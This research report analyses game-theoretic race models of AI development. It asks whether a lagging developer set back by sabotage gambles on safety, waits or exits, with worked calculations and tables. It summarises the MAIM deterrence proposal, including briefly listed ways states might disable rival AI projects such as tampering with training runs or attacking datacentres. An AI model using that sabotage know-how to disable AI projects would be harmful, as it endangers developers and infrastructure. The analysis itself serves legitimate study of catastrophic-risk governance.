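# How a setback changes the risks a lagging AI developer takes: what race models predict

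## The question and the parts of a race model

An AI race model uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It describes two or more developers, which may be companies or states, competing to be first to build a very powerful AI system. Each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers have mostly used these models to work out how dangerous a race is and what would make it less dangerous. This report addresses the narrower question of what a developer that is behind in capability, the laggard, does after sabotage or another shock to its project widens the gap between it and the developer that is ahead, the leader.

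After a setback, a lagging developer may gamble by choosing a faster or less certain path that raises both its chance of winning and the chance of disaster. It may carry on as before from a worse position, or it may exit and stop competing for the prize. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) compares developers to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cut a corner if they stand a fair chance of being caught. A runner who is far behind gives up, but one who is less far behind knows that cutting the corner is the only way left to win. A setback can therefore lead an honest runner to cheat, or a cheating runner to give up, depending on the runner's position beforehand.

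Other models give different answers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) concentrates on two patterns of play, and in both the lagging firm develops at full speed however far behind it is. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a general model of contests, a follower that is not far behind stays in, hoping to catch up with a risky move, and an agent who stops making an effort drops out for good. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models treat quitting differently. Development in Fudenberg and Koh's model has no direct cost, so a firm saves nothing by quitting, while in *Hail Mary Pass* an agent can choose to quit. Most disagreements among race models result from assumptions of this kind, which a reader can find and check.

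### What goes into a race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that is also the easiest to describe. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety level 0.8 scores 0.1, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety level 0.4, which scores 0.2. The less capable team therefore builds the AI, with a 60% chance of disaster.

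That subtraction is the trade-off between speed and safety. Every model discussed here has some form of it, and the form determines what counts as a gamble. For Armstrong and colleagues, a gamble is a lower *s*. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a player can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more, so gambling means deploying too early. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let a player only pause, with full safety, or race at a safety level of 0.85, which stands for a 15% risk of catastrophe. A laggard in that model can switch between the two options but can't become slightly more reckless.

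The prize is what a developer gains by being first. Usually only one developer wins it, but Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. Each firm earns a stream of profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a firm that is behind still has an income and gains by advancing.

In most of these models, disaster harms every developer no matter who caused it, so a laggard that holds back is still exposed to the leader's carelessness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case, in which the developer that comes second gets roughly nothing and suffers from a failed deployment just as the first one does. The expected harm from disaster is then the same whether a developer deploys or waits, so making disaster worse doesn't give either developer more reason to wait. Roussel and colleagues find that both states prefer to pause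 if the catastrophe is severe enough. The results differ because waiting reduces the risk of disaster in their model but not in Tan's. Tan's assumption seems hard to defend for a laggard whose rushed system would be more dangerous than the leader's, since that laggard does lower the chance of disaster by holding back.

Enmity, written *e*, is how bad a rival's safe victory is for a developer. Armstrong and colleagues give a team's own safe success a value of 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe success 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds the rival's success as bad as a disaster. They leave aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer the disaster. Stafford and colleagues use the same scale moved down by one, with 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for disaster. They remark that *e* measures equally well how desperate a developer is to win, which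 need not involve hatred. Their example is a new American weapon, which Russia might give up safety to match but Britain hardly would.

The value of *e* strongly affects how much risk a laggard will accept. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose to a safe leader if it keeps its precautions, an outcome worth 1 − *e* to it, but also has a reckless plan that brings a safe victory with probability *p* and a disaster otherwise. The plan is worth *p*, so the laggard prefers it whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *e*. The plan therefore needs a more than 70% chance of success when *e* is 0.3, but only a more than 20% chance when *e* is 0.8.

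Models also differ in what each player knows. Under public information, everyone knows all capabilities. Under private information, each developer knows only its own, and under no information, no developer knows any, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations had a good idea of their resources but very little idea of how hard AI would be. This matters here because a laggard can only respond to a gap it believes exists. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, where uncertainty about Germany's progress was part of the reason development took priority over caution. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

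The analyst then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give an example in *Against racing to AGI*, where they reconstruct a view that they go on to attack. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) Two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both racing is an equilibrium, because a state that stopped alone would fall from 2 to 0, even though both states would get more if both held back. Both holding back is not an equilibrium, because either state could move from 3 to 4 by racing.

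A game may also have several equilibria. Stafford and colleagues find several in their model and report the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results describe something like a best case.

The two states in that example are identical, so it cannot cover what happens when one of them falls behind. Modeling that requires a gap between the states. Roussel and colleagues include one, which produces a case they call Subversion, in which the leader finds it sensible to pause while the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking and races.

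### Sabotage as a policy

The question matters in practice because people are considering setting AI projects back on purpose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) brought the idea into policy debate in *Superintelligence Strategy*, calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state close to building AI vastly better than humans threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the rest. Rivals will therefore disable the project before it succeeds. They could spy on it, quietly tamper with training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, or fire missiles at it. Burying the datacentre deep underground would take years longer and still leave it open to hackers and insiders. In their account, every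 state can foresee such an attack, so none tries to build the system. Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as an account of how the great powers will deter one another, and they deny that they are advocating attacks.

How a damaged project behaves matters even if the threat of attack is meant to be enough, because a threat is persuasive only if a state is prepared to act on it, and whether acting makes sense depends on what the target does afterwards. If the target exits or continues from further back, the attacker has gained time. If it drops its precautions to make up the lost ground, it may cause the loss of control that the attacker feared. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some states would risk human extinction rather than lose, though they write this about racing in general and not about a state whose project has just been wrecked. How attacked states would respond remains in dispute.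 Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list it among their open research questions, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) casts doubt on whether nuclear-armed states would go to war over AI at all.

MAIM can apply to laggards as well as front-runners. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect an attack if *any* rival thinks its project is an unacceptable risk. A leader could easily think so of a laggard that is close behind and careless.

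### The laggard's risk and the risk of the whole race

How much risk the laggard takes is different from how likely the race is to end in disaster. Stafford and colleagues call the latter the overall disaster risk and define it as the probability that some player eventually causes a disaster. It often doesn't rise when the laggard becomes more reckless or fall when the laggard becomes more cautious.

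In Armstrong and colleagues' model under public information, the most capable team always wins and only the winner's precautions count, so the laggard cannot cause a disaster. It affects the risk only by pressuring the leader to hurry. The leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader takes 0.4 of the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 60%. If sabotage widens the gap to 0.4, the leader takes 0.8 of the precautions and the risk drops to 20%, entirely because the leader is more careful.

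Fudenberg and Koh separate the two risks in another way. In their model, the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and advances at a steady pace. A firm that is behind can race at full speed without adding to the danger until it catches up, so its speed is no guide to the risk of disaster, which depends on the leader. This result follows from the assumption that only the frontier is dangerous, which is open to doubt. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers an alternative in which a second firm near the frontier matters almost as much as the first. In that case, a setback to the second firm would make the race safer for a while, even if the firm responded by working faster.

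In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can cause the disaster itself by deploying a system it does not understand. The leader may then take more risk as well, to finish the race before that happens, so the danger of the race can rise by more than the laggard's own contribution. "Sabotage makes the laggard reckless" and "sabotage makes the race more dangerous" are therefore different predictions, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other.

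### Predictions about sabotage from models without sabotage

Almost none of these models include sabotage as a move. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capabilities are assigned at random once, and no player can change them afterwards. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a player's knowledge rises in levels and never falls. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pause, but pausing leaves their capability unchanged. An exception is *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which uses games where one state decides whether to start a preventive conflict over another's AI. However, those games are about how the threatened state might avert the conflict by signalling restraint, while the question here is about what happens after an attack.

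Instead, one solves the model twice, first with the gap as it was before the attack and then with the gap as it is afterwards, and treats the difference between the solutions as the effect of the attack. Economists call this comparative statics. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, compare a race in which the players are level with one in which a player is a step behind. If the player deploys early when behind but waits when level, one infers that an attack that knocked it back a step would lead it to deploy early.

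The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that how a developer fell behind doesn't affect what it does next. Stafford and colleagues look only at Markov-perfect equilibria, as do Fudenberg and Koh for most of their paper. In such an equilibrium, each player's choice is the best reply at every point of the race and depends only on the current state of the race. A developer that has always been one step behind must therefore act exactly like one that sabotage put one step behind yesterday. Real developers might act differently, because the victim of sabotage has learned something about its rival. It may expect another attack, and it may now find the prospect of that rival winning much harder to bear. The comparison leaves out these effects unless the analyst adds them, for example by raising *e* along with the gap.

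Stafford and colleagues ask whether outside powers should help or hinder one side to change the gap, and their model suggests they should in some cases. But they warn against generalizing too far from this result, because lowering enmity or dissuading both sides from deployment may work better. Their warning applies with more force to sabotage. Helping the leader and attacking the laggard could produce the same gap but very different races. An attack can destroy capability, slow later progress, drain money or show the victim how exposed it is, and these are separate inputs in a model. Predicting the effect of an attack therefore requires specifying which of them it changed.

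## First step: say what the setback changed, and make a first calculation

A little arithmetic is enough for a rough prediction of a setback's effect. The following model is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are arbitrary. It is also very simplified, since the laggard chooses only once, the leader does not react, and both know all the probabilities.

The laggard can wait, gamble or exit. Its payoffs follow the scale that Stafford and colleagues use, with 0 for winning, −*e* if the leader wins safely and −1 for disaster. A laggard that waits keeps all its precautions and wins with probability *q*; otherwise the leader wins. A laggard that gambles wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and loses to the leader the rest of the time. Staying in the race costs *c* either way. A laggard that exits saves that cost but leaves victory to the leader.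 The expected payoffs are:

- Waiting: −*e*(1 − *q*) − *c*
- Gambling: −*d* − *e*(1 − *w* − *d*) − *c*
- Exit: −*e*

Adding *e* to each line gives its value relative to exit. Waiting is worth *eq* − *c*, and gambling is worth *ew* − *d*(1 − *e*) − *c*. The disaster term is *d*(1 − *e*) and not *d* because a laggard that quits already expects −*e*, so a disaster costs it only the difference between −*e* and −1. The cost *c* is the same whether the laggard waits or gambles, so it drops out of that comparison. Gambling beats waiting when

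*e*(*w* − *q*) > *d*(1 − *e*).

The left side is the value of the extra chance of winning, and the right side is the loss from the extra danger. Suppose *e* is 0.8, *d* is 0.11 and *c* is 0.01, and that a setback changes only the two chances of winning.

| | *q* | *w* | Value of waiting | Value of gambling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the setback | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.374 | 0.368 | Wait |
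| After a moderate setback | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.110 | 0.248 | Gamble |
| After a severe setback | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.002 | −0.008 | Exit |

With these values of *e* and *d*, a gamble has to add at least 2.75 percentage points to the chance of winning. Before the setback it adds 2, so the developer waits. The moderate setback takes 33 points off the patient plan's chance of winning and only 15 off the gamble's, so the gamble now adds 20 points and the developer takes it. If the losses were reversed, with *q* at 0.33 and *w* at 0.17, the developer would wait, although the damage would look just as bad from outside. The prediction therefore depends on whether the setback hurts the patient plan more than the gamble, which can't be worked out from the size of the setback alone.

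The prediction of exit is less robust. After the severe setback, the gamble again adds only 2 points, so waiting is better than gambling. Exit beats waiting only because staying in costs slightly more than a 1% chance of winning is worth. If *c* were zero, the developer would stay in and wait. In the table, the danger of the gamble also stays at 11% even though its chance of winning has fallen to 3%. That makes sense if a rushed system is dangerous whether or not it comes first. If only the first system finished can cause a disaster, *d* should shrink along with *w*, to less than 1%. The gamble would then be worth 0.013, and the developer would gamble after the severe setback too.

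The developer's choice depends on its enmity as much as on the chances. After the moderate setback, a developer with enmity *e* below about 0.35 would wait, because losing to the leader would not be bad enough to justify an 11% risk of disaster.

### Matching the damage to the quantities

Using the model means expressing the damage as changes in *q*, *w*, *d*, *c* and *e*. The most useful distinction is between losing ground and losing speed. A developer loses ground when it loses finished work, such as a trained model, which takes a fixed amount of time to replace. It loses speed when its research slows down, so that all its remaining work takes longer.

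These can lead to opposite choices even when they look equally damaging. Suppose the leader has the same chance of finishing in every month, and only the first system to be finished matters. Before the setback, the patient plan has a 0.48 chance of finishing first. The hasty plan has a 0.61 chance, which consists of a 0.50 chance of winning and a 0.11 chance of disaster. If the laggard then loses enough ground to halve the patient plan's chance to 0.24, the hasty plan's chances of winning and of disaster also halve, because both plans are delayed by the same number of months. The laggard still narrowly prefers to wait (0.182 against 0.179).

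Suppose instead that the attack doubles the time that all the remaining work takes. The leader then has twice as long to finish before either plan does, so each plan's chance of coming first is squared. The patient plan's chance falls to 0.23, about where it fell before, but the hasty plan's falls only to 0.37, because the slowdown adds fewer months to the shorter plan. The hasty plan is now worth 0.22 and the patient plan 0.17.

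Losing ground can also lead a laggard to gamble if it knows roughly when the leader will finish. If the leader needs 12 months, and the laggard needs 11 under its patient plan or 6 under its hasty one, a three-month delay makes the patient plan too slow to win, but the hasty plan still finishes before the leader. The exception is a setback that destroys the system the developer would have rushed out. The patient plan might have replaced that system anyway, so *w* can fall further than *q*.

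Lost computing power can act as either kind of damage. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies that divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The race runs from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it takes 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research lengthens the race only to 22.1 months. The delay is small because research has diminishing returns, with four times the computing power only doubling the pace, and because the company's total computing power doubles every six months either way.

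Gan considers a company that slows down by choice, but the equation depends only on how much computing power research receives. A company that lost half its chips would face the same four-month delay if its remaining stock kept doubling every six months. With the same growth, losing nine-tenths would stretch the 18 months to about 33. If the company lost half its chips and its stock also stopped growing, the equation gives about 45 months. By this estimate, whether the victim can keep buying hardware matters more than how much an attack destroys.

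The effect of losing staff depends on who leaves. Losing safety researchers slows a developer's patient plan but hardly harms its hasty plan, which skips most of the safety work, so the developer becomes more likely to gamble. If it loses the engineers who would have carried out the rush, *w* falls too.

A developer may also stop trusting its own systems, for instance because it suspects tampering. Checking everything then takes longer, which lowers *q*, and a system released without those checks is more likely to fail or cause a disaster. At high enmity, this added danger hardly discourages a gamble. After the moderate setback, a developer with *e* at 0.8 would still prefer the hasty plan even if it ended in disaster every time it didn't win, which is 65% of cases. At *e* = 0.5, the developer would stop gambling once *d* reached 20%. Distrust restrains a desperate developer mainly by lowering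 *w*. If the suspect system had only a 17% chance of winning, the developer would wait. Tampering that the developer hasn't noticed doesn't affect its choice, though it does change its real chances.

An attack can change the developer's choice without doing any damage. Before the setback, the developer switches from waiting to gambling once *e* rises above about 0.85. If a failed attack makes the prospect of the attacker's victory harder to bear, and so raises *e* from 0.8 to 0.9, the developer gambles with its capability intact. The same rise also changes the prediction for the severe setback from exit to gambling, because gambling is then worth 0.006 more than exit. An attack meant to drive a rival out of the race could therefore lead it to gamble instead. Enmity is the hardest input to measure, and a forecast of exit that ignores it deserves little confidence.

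Fear of the leader's carelessness works the same way. If a win by the leader causes a disaster with probability *h*, losing is worth −(*e* + *h*(1 − *e*)) to the laggard instead of −*e*. A laggard with *e* at 0.8 that thinks *h* is 0.5 will therefore behave as though *e* were 0.9.

### When every developer, or only one, loses resources

The calculation so far takes the chances of winning as given. But a developer that has lost money or computing power also has to decide where to cut, and that decision affects how dangerous its system will be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but delays arrival. In the model, if the same pool of resources is spread over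 more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the conditional disaster risk (the chance of disaster once someone reaches AGI) rises.

In the model, firms expect to gain from the achievement of AGI if the market is smaller than a critical size. In a larger market they expect to lose from it, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

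Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on conditional disaster risk depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms have room to spend on both goals, while with many firms they make it more dangerous. If a setback takes resources from every firm, AGI arrives later, but in a small field it can also be more dangerous.

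A race in which the rivals damage each other would fit that description. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models such a race as a game between the United States and China in which each can choose to sabotage the other. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but when the game is played only once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

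Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result compares races in which all the firms have more resources or all have fewer, so it doesn't cover an attack on one laggard. Fudenberg and Koh also class the model as a static game, in which firms make their decisions only once, so it doesn't cover a loss halfway through the race either.

A simplified version, again an illustration and not the published proof, helps show why the sign changes and what happens when only one firm loses. Each firm spends a share *y* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Reaching AGI first and safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to everyone. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability *y*². A firm that spent everything on speed would finish at a rate of 10% a year, and firms discount the future by 5% a year.

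Call *U* the value to a firm of the race while it is still undecided. A firm that finishes first gets 1 − 2*y*² on average, and it finishes at a rate proportional to *y*, so its gains build up in proportion to *y*(1 − 2*y*²). The benefit of slightly more speed is the slope of that expression, 1 − 6*y*². The cost is that the race is likelier to end, and the firm then gives up *U*. It chooses the *y* at which the two are equal, which makes the chance that its system causes a disaster

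*y*² = (1 − *U*)/6.

A firm takes more care the more it expects to gain if the race continues. The critical market size in this version is five firms, where *U* is exactly zero.

| Chance that the firm's system causes a disaster | No loss | Every firm loses half its resources | This firm alone loses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 13.7% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| Ten firms | 18.2% | 18.0% | 18.7% |

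A loss that hits every firm postpones AGI, and the effect on care changes sign between two firms and ten. With two firms, each expects to benefit from AGI, so the delay lowers *U* and they take less care. With ten firms, each expects to suffer from AGI, so the delay raises *U* and they take slightly more care.

A loss that hits one firm while its rivals spend as before postpones very little, because the rivals are as fast as ever. The firm is now less likely to win. Its *U* falls and its system becomes more dangerous in both cases, so the sign no longer changes between them. These effects are only a percentage point or two, and a different curve for the danger would give different numbers. But the direction agrees with the simpler calculation at the start, in which a developer has less reason to be careful when its prospects from being patient have worsened and its rivals' have not.

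*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) changes conditions for one developer at a time. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Higher performance also makes a system harder to keep safe, and θ measures how much harder.

A smaller budget can make a project safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, even before the developer changes how it divides that budget. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and that a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster loses half its computing power but divides the rest in the same proportions. If θ is 2, the drop in capability reduces the risk by more than the lost safety work raises it, and the chance of avoiding disaster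 rises to 85%. If θ is 0.5, the lost safety work matters more, and the chance falls to 77%.

When Jensen and colleagues let the developers choose that division, they find that making computing power cheaper for one developer at first makes the race less safe, unless θ is low. Once it becomes cheap enough, the favoured developer can both win and be careful, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. Sabotaging a laggard is like raising the price it pays for computing power. Unless θ is low, this should make the race safer, because the leader has less to fear. If θ is low, both developers would otherwise invest in safety, and a wider gap leads the weaker one to cut corners.

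These results come from solving the model numerically at many points and are not general proofs. Jensen and colleagues also don't allow a developer to leave the race, and they warn that their model probably works poorly when a developer would want to leave. It is therefore more reliable for moderate losses than for severe ones.

### Whether the gap closes or compounds

How far *q* falls also depends on what happens to the gap in the years after the attack. A laggard can wait if gaps tend to close by themselves. Sytsma (2026) models when this happens in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The model has a leading and a following economy, which may be countries or blocs, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it on.

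If hardware is plentiful and any temporary head start has worn off, two equations describe the gaps in technology and use:

- Yearly change in the technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × use gap
- Yearly change in the use gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × use gap

The two λs measure how fast each gap changes on its own. They are usually negative, because followers imitate leaders and knowledge spreads; a value of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years. β measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. Both gaps close if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than β × ρ; otherwise they compound.

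Sytsma's scenarios include a "scaling wall", with both λs at −0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. The product of the λs is 0.0625, well above βρ, which is 0.005, so the gaps close. In a "development flywheel", both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. Each gap would shrink on its own, but the product of the λs is 0.04, far below βρ at 0.81, so the gaps eventually double about once a year if hardware isn't a constraint. AI that speeds up AI research can also widen the gaps by pushing λ₁ above zero, but the flywheel scenario doesn't depend on this.

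These conditions don't depend on the size of the gap. A single blow, however heavy, leaves the laggard further behind but doesn't change whether the gap then closes. That depends on the rates, so an attack has a lasting effect on the dynamics only if it changes the rates. For example, if the victim lost access to the leader's published research and λ₁ rose from −0.25 to 0 as a result, the gap in the scaling-wall case would slowly grow instead of closing. Sytsma notes that the conclusion would change if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, since very large gaps might then stop growing.

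Damage to the laggard's hardware has a further effect when hardware is scarce. In this model, a shortage limits how much more the leader can use AI than the laggard, because the leader also needs more hardware. If the laggard loses hardware, the hardware gap widens, the gap in use can widen with it, and the leader learns more from experience than the laggard does. The leader can also spend its higher income on still more hardware. So a shortage that at first limited the leader's advantage may later help preserve it.

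How much a laggard gains by waiting rather than gambling depends on whether the gap is closing or compounding. A laggard that waits regains some of what it lost if the gap closes, but if the gap compounds, each year of waiting lowers *q* further. Sytsma finds that a follower achieves much more by intervening while the gap is small, so a laggard that intends to act has a reason to act at once. Acting need not mean gambling, though. Sytsma's model doesn't include a choice about safety and assumes that nobody loses control of their AI, so a follower in it can invest more but can't cut corners.

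It is also unclear which case applies. Sytsma lets β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because nobody has evidence from which to estimate them. But even if the gap closes over time, the laggard may not benefit in a short race. If the gap had a half-life of five years, about four-fifths of it would remain at the end of the 18 months that Gan allows for the race.

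## Deploying early or waiting until it is safe

The first calculation took the chances of winning as given. Stafford and colleagues derive them from a race in which the players learn over time, so waiting makes a player's own technology safer but gives its rival time to win. The players are two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. The working paper has circulated since 2022. Its November 2022 draft is labelled preliminary, and Fudenberg and Koh still cited that draft in September 2026.

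### The rules of the race

Each player has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both players can see both levels. In every period, they simultaneously decide whether to deploy the technology and which version to use. A player can deploy any version up to its own knowledge level. At level 2, it can deploy fully (the level-2 version), partly (the weaker level-1 version, which it understands better) or not at all. At level 1, it can only deploy fully or not at all. At the end of the period, each player below level 3 moves up a level with probability α. Level 3 represents complete mastery, where deployment always works and never causes a disaster, so a player that reaches it alone wins immediately.

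Below level 3, an attempt to deploy can end in three ways:

- It causes a disaster, with probability δ0 for full deployment and a smaller probability δ1 for partial deployment.
- It fails harmlessly, with probability σ1 for the level-1 version and a smaller probability σ2 for the more powerful level-2 version.
- Otherwise it succeeds and wins the race.

If both players deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. When the versions are equally capable, chance decides who goes first. If neither player wins or causes a disaster, the race continues. As before, the payoffs are 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for disaster.

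A player's risk of disaster depends on how close the capability it deploys is to the limit of its knowledge. A player at level 2 can deploy level-1 capability at the low risk δ1, while a player at level 1 has to accept the higher risk δ0 to deploy the same capability.

A setback changes that difference. Suppose the two players are tied at level 2, and sabotage sets one of them back to level 1. Stafford and colleagues call (2,2) the tie state and (2,1) the gap state. Knowledge never falls in their model, so we predict the effect of a setback by comparing the two states.

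### When the gap is more dangerous than the tie

Their main result on this point, Proposition 2, compares the overall disaster risk in the two states. It depends on the product *e*(1 − σ1). Stafford and colleagues call 1 − σ1 "low-tech performance", although it is really the chance that a level-1 deployment settles the race either way, by victory or by disaster. For some threshold τ:

- if *e*(1 − σ1) is above τ, the gap is riskier than the tie;
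- if it is between 2δ1 and τ, the tie is riskier;
- if it is 2δ1 or less, there is no risk in either state, because nobody deploys before reaching level 3.

Stafford and colleagues prove this for a low enough δ1, an intermediate δ0, and a rate of progress α that is either low enough or high enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers found the same broad pattern numerically for many other values. The proposition establishes only that τ lies between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1.

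The lower boundary comes from comparing waiting with one partial deployment. Two tied players who both wait are equally likely to reach level 3 first, so waiting is worth −*e*/2 to each. One partial deployment ends that wait with probability 1 − σ1 but causes a disaster with probability δ1. It is better than waiting if (*e*/2)(1 − σ1) > δ1, or equivalently *e*(1 − σ1) > 2δ1.

For a laggard, the minimal calculation gives a similar rule. If waiting is hopeless, *q* is 0. The gamble wins with probability *w* = 1 − σ1 − δ0 and causes a disaster with probability *d* = δ0. Gambling then beats waiting when *e*(1 − σ1 − δ0) > δ0(1 − *e*), and adding *e*δ0 to both sides leaves

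*e*(1 − σ1) > δ0.

Falling behind therefore gives a developer more to lose by waiting, because it now expects close to −*e* instead of −*e*/2. But the only version it can still deploy has also become much more dangerous for it to use. A hostile laggard with a decent chance of success deploys anyway, while a weaker or less hostile one waits. In their summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and colleagues say that a cautious laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

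### A worked example

To illustrate the proposition, Stafford and colleagues set δ0 to 0.11, δ1 to 0.01, σ2 to 0.75 and α to 0.01, and let *e* and σ1 vary. They also require that a more capable version always has a better chance of winning, so σ1 − σ2 must exceed δ0 − δ1, and σ1 + δ0 must be below 1. With these values, σ1 must be between 0.85 and 0.89.

When σ1 = 0.86, a player at level 2 that deploys partly has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster on each try. Deploying fully would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point and its chance of disaster by ten. A player at level 1 has only a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. With these numbers, the model gives the following outcomes for the whole race. In each row, any player at level 2 deploys partly, which is its best choice at the levels of enmity discussed here.

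| | Victim wins | Rival wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the setback (tie) | 46.6% | 46.6% | 6.8% |
| After the setback, if the victim waits | 2.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% |
| After the setback, if the victim deploys | 11.4% | 47.9% | 40.7% |

Deploying raises the laggard's chance of winning by 9 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 34. Deploying can still be the better choice for the laggard, because most of the added disasters replace outcomes in which the rival would have won. At *e* = 0.9, the laggard values waiting at −0.88 and deploying at −0.84, so it deploys. At *e* = 0.7, it values waiting at −0.70 and deploying at −0.74, so it waits.

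The switch comes at an enmity of about 0.79, where *e*(1 − σ1) is about 0.11. Other permitted values of σ1 give a τ between roughly 0.110 and 0.113. The value of τ is so close to δ0 because waiting is almost hopeless here. A player needs 100 periods on average to move up a level, and the leader will usually have won long before that.

In this example, the sabotaged developer gambles by keeping its existing plan. The danger is that it continues to deploy level-1 capability, as it did before the setback, even though it now understands the technology less well. An observer who watched only for more ambitious projects would miss this.

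The effects on the danger of the race are also very lopsided. If the victim holds back, the setback lowers the overall disaster risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the race is about as likely to end in disaster with one player deploying carefully as with two. If the victim deploys, the risk is six times as high. The setback lowers the risk more with other inputs, such as the values behind the first row of the next table, where the leader also holds back and the risk falls from 8.7% to 3.7%. But the jump at the threshold is a reason for caution, since nobody could measure a government's enmity precisely enough to tell 0.78 from 0.80.

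### Pushing the laggard further back

In the basic model, a player two levels behind has already lost, because its rival has reached the safe level. Stafford and colleagues therefore also study a version in which level 3 is as risky as the others, so the race can continue with a large gap. In this version, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest of the three when either is low.

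This seems to clash with their image of the runner who is too far behind to bother cheating, but "further behind" can mean two things. In the extension, the gap can grow because the leader advances, while the laggard's level-1 technology works as well as before. Sabotage may instead damage the laggard's own ability to deploy anything. In the worked example at *e* = 0.9, if an attack also made the laggard's version less effective but no safer, the laggard would wait once its chance of success fell from 3% to below about 1.5%.

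A heavy attack could therefore lead a laggard to hold back, whereas a moderate one would lead it to gamble. But Stafford and colleagues expect that a frustrated laggard that is too weak to compete will become more reckless as it starts to catch up, so the dangerous period after a severe setback may come during the recovery.

The number of players also matters. A three-player race is safest with one leader and two laggards if enmity or low-tech performance is low, and with all three tied if both are high. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either arrangement. Setting back one of three equal developers can therefore reduce the risk even when setting back a second would raise it again.

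In another extension, Stafford and colleagues consider disasters that mainly harm the state that causes them. Their example is the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The leader in such a race has no reason to rush to prevent the laggard's disaster. The laggard is still tempted to rush, because it weighs the same chance of victory against the same harm to itself. Stafford and colleagues again find that both of their main propositions hold.

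### Safer technology and riskier choices

Stafford and colleagues show that helping to make a desperate laggard's technology safer can backfire through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Lowering δ0 makes each full deployment less dangerous, but it can also lead players to deploy fully when they would otherwise have held back.

One of the paper's examples starts in the gap state with *e* = 0.3, σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05, δ1 = 0.05 and α = 0.25. The paper describes how the equilibrium changes as δ0 falls, and the overall risk in each case follows from the model's rules.

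| Risk of each full deployment (δ0) | What the players do | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy partly | 3.7% |
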